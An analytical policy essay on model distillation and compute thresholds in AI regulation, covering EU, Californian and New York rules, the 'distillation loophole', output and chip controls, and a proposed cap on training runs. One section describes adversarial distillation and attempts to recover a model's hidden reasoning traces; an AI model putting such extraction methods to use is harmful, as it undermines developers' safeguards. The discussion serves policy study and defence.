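Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine samples for every one it kept (a ratio assumed for illustration), generating them all would have taken about a thousandth of the compute used to train V3-Base, the model R1 was built from. A rule that counts the compute used to generate the text, but not the compute used to train the teacher, therefore adds very little for this kind of distillation.

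### The American rules

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, the order used the standard method of adding pre-training and post-training compute, and didn't include compute used to generate synthetic data.

California kept the 10²⁶ figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. The law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. It doesn't mention a teacher's training or the generation of synthetic data. A frontier model's compute would therefore seem to count toward the total for a student that starts from its parameters, but not for one that learns only from its outputs.

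New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally applied directly to models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The clause applied only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

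The clause's $5 million limit would have exempted many students. DeepSeek's widely quoted budget for V3 was about $6 million, for roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same price, $5 million buys about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter student on about 6.5 trillion tokens, leaving aside the cost of running the teacher. In the example, scoring the text and training the student would cost only about $1.5 million. That student would also have fallen outside the clause because its teacher, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, isn't a frontier model under New York's definition. VibeThinker-1.5B, whose further training cost $7,800, would have been far below the limit.

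Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the distillation clause from New York's RAISE Act, along with a requirement that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million. The new definition of a frontier model follows California's. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

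### What the counts leave out

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that such rules measure a shrinking part of what makes models capable. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, so it was a reasonable guide to capability. Distillation makes it a weaker guide because it uses compute in three places (training the teacher, running the teacher and training the student), while most policies count only the last. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train.

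They also estimate that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training. The estimate must rest on a guess about GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A quarter of that is 2.1 × 10²³. If GPT-4o wrote each of the 400 billion synthetic tokens once, it would have used

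2.1 × 10²³ / (2 × 400 billion) ≈ 260 billion parameters per token

Counting the drafts that Microsoft revised or threw away would raise the compute further. But adding 25% for synthetic data brings phi-4 only to about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. An increase of that size changes a model's legal status only if the model was already close to the threshold, and the writers call phi-4 an extreme case. The EU's count excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o, which was probably far more than the compute used to write the data.

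The EU's guidelines also exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had models create practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Existing definitions don't clearly cover the compute used to create these.

### Counting everything the developer spent

Casper and colleagues propose that developers count all the compute used to produce the final system, including any used to train a teacher model. Otherwise, a company could train a large model, distil it into a smaller student and report only the student's compute. They call this the "distillation loophole" and argue that accounting standards that leave it open may have little effect. They say 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum has this loophole.

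DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from R1, but its $6 million budget doesn't include R1's training. The missing amount may be fairly small in this case, since the 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek spent turning V3-Base into R1 would cost about $300,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Leaving out the teacher's training is a much bigger loophole when the teacher is a separate and much larger model, as Behemoth was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

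Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free, such as open-weight models and public datasets. Every developer can use these resources, and records of how they were made are often incomplete. Regulators could still count the compute behind anything the same company had released within, say, the previous six months, so that it couldn't publish a half-finished model just to exclude its compute. The EU's guidelines also exempt public synthetic data, but they have no such rule for a company's own recent releases. A company could therefore publish text generated by its teacher model, train its own student model on it and leave out the compute used to generate it.

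They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost. A developer that buys answers from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to produce them, but it does know what it paid. The EU asks developers for compute estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is hard to meet without knowing the teacher model's size.

Under these principles, the example student's total would depend on who trained the teacher. If the student's developer did, the total would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer downloaded an open-weight teacher that another company had trained, the total would be 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, because the developer would have used compute only for scoring and for training the student. This total makes sense as a measure of the compute the developer used, but it is less useful as a measure of what the student can do, since the two students could be identical.

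### Too little or too much

Counting only the student's training compute understates its capabilities, but adding all of the teacher's would make very weak models look like frontier models. Suppose a shop trains a 100-million-parameter model to sort customer emails, using 1 billion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter teacher. Training the small model takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Adding the teacher's training would raise the total to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Act would let the shop argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, but the shop would still have to notify the Commission.

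If a rule divided the teacher's compute among its students, a company could lower each student's share by training more of them. With 100 students, each would be assigned 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting is even harder when the teacher learned from another model. NVIDIA used phi-4 to write training data, and phi-4 had learned from GPT-4o, so a full count for NVIDIA's model would have to include both. DeepSeek's V3-Base may have learned from OpenAI models' answers that happened to be on the web, and nobody could say how much of OpenAI's compute to add for that.

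The scaling laws of Busbridge and colleagues show roughly how far off both counts can be. In the earlier example, a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens with a teacher's help. Under the law for ordinary training, it would have needed a little under 60 billion tokens to reach the same loss alone. That is about three times the compute of its own training, so the student-only count is too low by a factor of about three for this student. Counting all three steps gives 63 times the compute of its own training, which is too high by a factor of about 20.

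These figures are for text prediction, and the saving can be far larger on mathematics tests, as in Ho's examples. Regulators can't correct the count by adding a standard share of the teacher's compute, because the right share would depend on the task.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, according to its *General FAQ*, which could cover a student that is more capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but it must find that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. Someone therefore has to notice that the student is that capable. The 10²⁵ rule has the advantage that developers can estimate their compute before training starts.

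### Who trains the student

A company that distils its own frontier model has already trained one, so rules aimed at developers still apply to it. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. But a duty that applies only to particular frontier models doesn't necessarily cover the smaller student model.

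In Europe, a student model may have the same regulatory status as its teacher if one company develops both. The guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller version still counts as general-purpose if the model it came from did. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the teacher's training compute. A student that starts from random parameters also has its own pre-training run, so it could count as a new model.

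A company might also keep the teacher to itself and sell only the student. The guidelines count a model as on the EU market if the company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Training a commercial student could be such a process, though the guidelines don't give it as an example.

An outside company can avoid these rules more easily. If it trains a student model from scratch on another company's outputs, it may never have trained a frontier model itself, in which case California's and New York's rules for frontier developers don't apply to it. If it instead fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model, the EU holds it responsible as the provider of the result only if it changed the model significantly. The indicative test is whether the changes took more than a third of the original training compute. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen models, it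 trained them on roughly 10 billion tokens in total, while such base models are trained on trillions. The distillation therefore took less than 1% of the original compute, so by this test DeepSeek would not be responsible as the provider of the resulting models.

Yet the 32-billion-parameter student it produced did far better on AIME than Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size. The Commission could decide that such a change in capability is significant despite the small amount of compute. Any of these rules would be harder to apply to a company that secretly trains on another's outputs, as Anthropic alleges three Chinese companies did. A regulator would need to identify the teacher model before deciding how much compute to count.

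## What the split means for oversight based on compute

A student model can learn much of a teacher model's skill with a tiny fraction of the teacher's training compute. Some people think governments should still monitor the largest training runs, because those runs give the earliest warning of danger. Others think this oversight fails once a capability has spread to ordinary hardware. They want governments to control what leaves the large model, or to cap training runs so that no dangerous teacher exists. Each position depends on whether large models are needed to discover a capability and whether they are needed to run it.

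### Watching the largest runs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues for watching the biggest developers. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more developers can afford a model of any given ability. But the same progress lets the biggest spenders build more capable models, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. Pilz and colleagues want these companies to test for new dangers and share what they find. Governments could then build defences before the same capability becomes widely available.

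On this argument, a compute threshold works as an alarm despite distillation, as long as the large model came first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in 2024, similarly treats training compute as an initial filter for which models regulators should examine. The examination then determines what the developer has to do.

The value of the alarm depends on how long it leaves for preparation:

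warning time = time from discovery to release + time from release to the first comparable model outside the developer's control

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, so defenders have that long after a closed model's release before open-weight models catch up. If the developer discovers the capability three months before release (an invented figure), the total warning time is 7 to 10 months, but defenders get the extra three months only if the developer tells them.

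OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already said that Astra might reach this level, which requires stronger safeguards before release. The warning came from a leading developer, as Pilz and colleagues would expect, but it was based on tests of the model rather than a count of FLOP, and OpenAI decided when to publish it.

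Governments may get some warning even before a model is trained. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes the hacking skills of recent models as following a long-standing trend, with no unexpected jump. If that's right, governments can prepare for next year's models now. But the Forum's members build these models and have an interest in making their progress look predictable.

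The time after release also tends to shrink. Sytsma (2026) models this in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for the research organisation RAND. In the model, each actor weighs a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring and the authorities have more of them to stop, so controls can weaken even if the policy doesn't change.

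A simple calculation shows how much time a control might buy. Suppose that reproducing a capability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls sixfold each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for training compute. The cost is then about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $460,000 after three. If a control multiplies the cost by *k*, it delays everyone by

log *k* / log 6 years

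Doubling the cost delays the date by less than five months, and raising it tenfold delays it by about fifteen. Distillation brings the date forward, by about seven months if it cuts the cost to a third, which is consistent with Ho's guess of a several-fold saving.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. He would use the delay to develop safeguards and defences, particularly controls on whatever else a person needs to turn the capability into harm. For a biological weapon, that might include laboratory materials, which could stay scarce even after capable models become easy to get.

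This is a good argument for using the warning well, but it assumes that the compute threshold flags the right models. Epoch guesses that GPT-5's training compute was below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. If that is right, the threshold would have missed the best model OpenAI had released. A lower threshold would have caught it, but would also have covered more developers.

Defenders also need to act within the warning time. A company can often fix a flaw in its own software in weeks, but replacing old equipment in a hospital or power grid may take years. All measured lags between large and small models, and between closed and open ones, are shorter than that.

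### When the capability runs on ordinary hardware

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds as governments currently use them are likely to fail. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and people are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Small recent models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, so a fixed FLOP threshold soon stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones.

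In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and worked out how large a model had to be to reach a given average on six tests. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, almost exactly the pace that Xiao and colleagues found for capability density. However, both results come from public benchmarks, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models for them.

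He then estimated how much compute models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake imagery. He based the size of each campaign on a real past case. A single Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop could handle much of the range he estimated for every campaign. Ten V100s would cover even his highest estimates and cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. American export controls apply to neither chip.

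Regulators might respond by lowering the limits on compute. Puri tested this idea by measuring the compute used in five ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and filtering spam. Each took more than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop much normal business and research first.

The study is more convincing about hardware than about the models. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns, though he cites some evidence that they are, including an experiment in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The campaigns he studies also need only fluent text, convincing voices or realistic images. Compute thresholds mainly target rarer and graver harms, such as attacks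 on infrastructure, and can give useful warning of those harms even if they miss fraud.

The third view, that running a capability also takes scale, matters for more serious harms. But people can rent the hardware to run models too large for a laptop. AISI's test runs with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 each, which wouldn't deter many attackers. The need for scale therefore helps oversight only if the companies that rent out computing power check who is using it and for what.

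Another response is to regulate models by what they can do instead of by compute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set obligations by capability. Companies training frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. In principle, a capability rule could cover a very capable student model, however little compute its training took.

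But someone has to find out what each model can do. The leaderboard that Puri used listed thousands of models, and regulators can't test all of them for hacking or biology skills. To choose which ones to test, a capability rule would probably still start from a compute count, with exceptions for students that do unexpectedly well on tests.

### Controlling outputs, weights and access

If small models depend on a large teacher, controlling the teacher may do more good than counting its students' FLOP. A company can secure its model's weights, restrict who may use the model, and hide some of the model's output. In 2026, the US government began to treat unauthorised distillation as a security problem.

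On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent government departments a memorandum about distillation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also promised to work with American AI companies to identify this activity, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Kratsios acknowledged that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A later presidential memorandum told defence and intelligence officials to help willing companies protect frontier models from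 theft or replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

Congress has moved more slowly. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the draft covered entities in China and Russia. The draft also encouraged a government-backed centre where companies could share information about distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing such information among themselves.

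Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November. A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was introduced on 22 October and went to the House science committee. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it would have NIST, the government's standards agency, define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. George Whitesides, one of its sponsors, argued that each month rivals can't copy American models gives more time to build safeguards. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

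For now, the main threat to distillers is sanctions. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Distillation itself isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Johnson also points out that ownership of the data in AI systems is contested, which makes it harder to say what a distiller has stolen.

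### How hacking skill passes to a student

Companies have hidden their models' reasoning traces partly because the traces are good training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much the traces matter for hacking. OpenAI trained two students from the same pretrained model, using a teacher's work on programming and defensive security. One student saw the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that an ordinary user sees, and the other saw the exact traces.

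After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. Both students then went through reinforcement learning. Afterward, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest amount of compute tested, and the other did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this was inference compute.

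A possible explanation is that a student trained on full traces learns to write long ones itself, so a tight budget cuts it off before it reaches an answer. Reinforcement learning may also help the other student develop its own reasoning. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of hacking skill. That seems fair for attackers who can afford long runs, the ones governments worry about most. But OpenAI has to show customers some output, and the experiment can't show how much skill the visible answers and summaries passed on, because it only compares exact traces with summaries.

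A company also cannot solve the problem by withholding only dangerous answers. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless programming work may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. This is plausible because Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise handwritten 3s from a teacher model's answers about other digits.

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, attempts to recover the hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a copier now needs about 270 times as many attempts to collect the same number of traces. In the simple cost model above, a 270-fold increase would delay copying by about three years.

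The real delay is likely to be much shorter, because a copier will switch to whichever route is now cheapest, such as training on answers and summaries or on traces from an open-weight model. Even a very effective defence against harvesting may also leave enough data to teach a narrow skill. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* reports that Anthropic said in October that new measures had reduced the data harvested from its models by about 90% to 99%. A cut of that size to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic had earlier attributed to three Chinese companies would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train its R1 student models, though not every exchange makes a useful training example.

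RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at incentives. It argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change why distillation is attractive, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. Governments might therefore also need broader policies.

### How much there is to protect

All these measures are less useful if distillation contributes little to rivals' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk and Toner also doubt that it is the main cause. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford worries about the practice but concedes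 that nobody knows how much capability it transfers.

The sceptics argue persuasively that the public evidence consists mostly of counts of accounts and exchanges, which can't show how good a model would have been without them. Yet distillation could explain only a small part of what Chinese companies have achieved and still matter for timing. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, fears that it will help China remain "an even faster follower". If distillation cuts the cost of catching up by two-thirds, it saves about seven months, which is the average lag Epoch found between Chinese and American models. If it cuts the cost by only a quarter, it saves about two months. Nobody has published measurements good enough to choose between those figures.

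*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters review carried by The Straits Times, shows that distillation from American models is widespread in China. The review covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. China's government encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, though it doesn't tell companies to copy American models.

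One of the papers shows how little compute this can take. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens (a generous assumption), one pass through them would take

6 × 72 billion × 10,750 × 10,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

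which is less than a two-thousandth of the lowest European threshold. The same researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. If they're right, a company that only distils will stay behind the leaders, though it may not stay far behind.

Cheap training through distillation could undercut American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because a team can keep a useful answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. But Reuters found that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. Developers still need chips to build a good base model, carry out reinforcement learning and serve millions of users. Chip controls and output controls therefore cover different parts of the process,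 and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the White House should combine them.

The government has since tightened the chip controls, though not explicitly for this reason. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties also want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

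Distillation from open-weight teachers is the hardest gap to close. Anyone who has downloaded R1 can generate as many traces as they like without an account that a company could suspend. If a Chinese developer distils a closed American model and then publishes the student's parameters, later developers can learn from the student instead. Controls on the American model's outputs can delay the first copy but do very little to prevent later ones.

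### Capping the largest runs

A more drastic option is to stop the training runs that would produce new teachers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty for this purpose in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require countries to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also have to monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and restrict some kinds of AI research.

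A cap at this level would have prevented the best-known case of distillation. R1's base model took more than three times the compute allowed, so DeepSeek couldn't legally have trained it, and no smaller models could have been distilled from R1. Phi-4's own pre-training would have fallen just under the cap, but training its teacher, GPT-4o, almost certainly took more compute than the cap allows.

Large runs are also much easier to detect than distillation. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 chips would take about five years. Distilling R1 into its 32-billion-parameter student took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 chips could perform in less than four days. If inspectors count only the distillation, that is below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring of training would begin. Once a teacher is available, limits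 on training compute at these levels do little to stop people from copying it.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training wouldn't remove models that already exist. Thousands of people have copies of open-weight models that took more compute than that, and they could go on using them to train smaller ones. The cap would prevent capabilities beyond those of existing models, unless someone found a way to reach them with less compute. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. That is a reason to restrict research as well as training, as MIRI proposes. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly without new large models to experiment on and distil, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

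Because the treaty limits FLOP and not model size, it would also catch a small model that needed an enormous training run. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a 7-billion-parameter model on at most about 24 trillion tokens. The cap fails only if a small model can reach the capabilities it is meant to prevent without a larger model's help and using less compute than the cap allows.

The larger obstacle is political. The United States and China would both have to accept the cap, let inspectors verify it and give up whatever benefits larger models would have brought. American policy on distillation currently has nearly the opposite aim of preserving a lead at the frontier. Negotiators would also need to agree on the danger before seeing it, since the cap is meant to prevent anyone from building the model that would demonstrate it.

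### Which answers survive

The table shows how each position fares under the three views of discovering and running capabilities.

| Position | A large model has to come first | Small models can do without a large teacher | Running a capability also takes scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch the largest runs | Gives warning until students catch up | Misses small developers, unless they need as much total compute | Stays useful for longer, because the full capability needs large hardware |
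| Expect oversight of training to fail after discovery | Correct | Correct, and it may fail before discovery too | Correct for narrow skills, but less so for the hardest tasks |
| Control outputs, weights and access | Most useful here, unless the teacher is open-weight | Only slows others down | Protecting the weights matters more than hiding outputs |
| Cap the largest runs | Prevents new teachers but leaves existing ones | Works only if unaided small models would need more compute than the cap allows | Works, and chip controls can also limit use |

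GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability is a test case. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September 2026, and DeepSeek launched an upgraded version of its V4.1-Flash model 46 days later, on 17 October. The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that both this model and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had relied heavily on Astra's outputs, according to The Indian Express. None of the three companies immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. The report does not establish that either model can hack as well as Astra.

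If a large model had to come first, OpenAI's tests gave defenders advance warning, though possibly only a few weeks. In that case, tighter control of Astra's outputs would have been the most valuable measure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which protects reasoning traces better, on 17 November, a month after DeepSeek's launch. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly have prevented Astra, so DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had to learn from older models.

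If small models don't need a large teacher, DeepSeek would have developed the skill anyway, perhaps a few months later. Governments monitoring OpenAI would have learned that the skill was possible, but not who would develop it next.

The third view predicts that the students will do well on short hacking tasks and fall behind on long attacks. An earlier DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, fits that pattern: it lagged further behind on AISI's simulated network attack than on the short tasks. AISI could run the same two tests on V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If both models matched Astra on the short tasks but failed on the simulated attack, governments would have more reason to monitor who rents large amounts of computing power and less reason to worry about models that run on a laptop.
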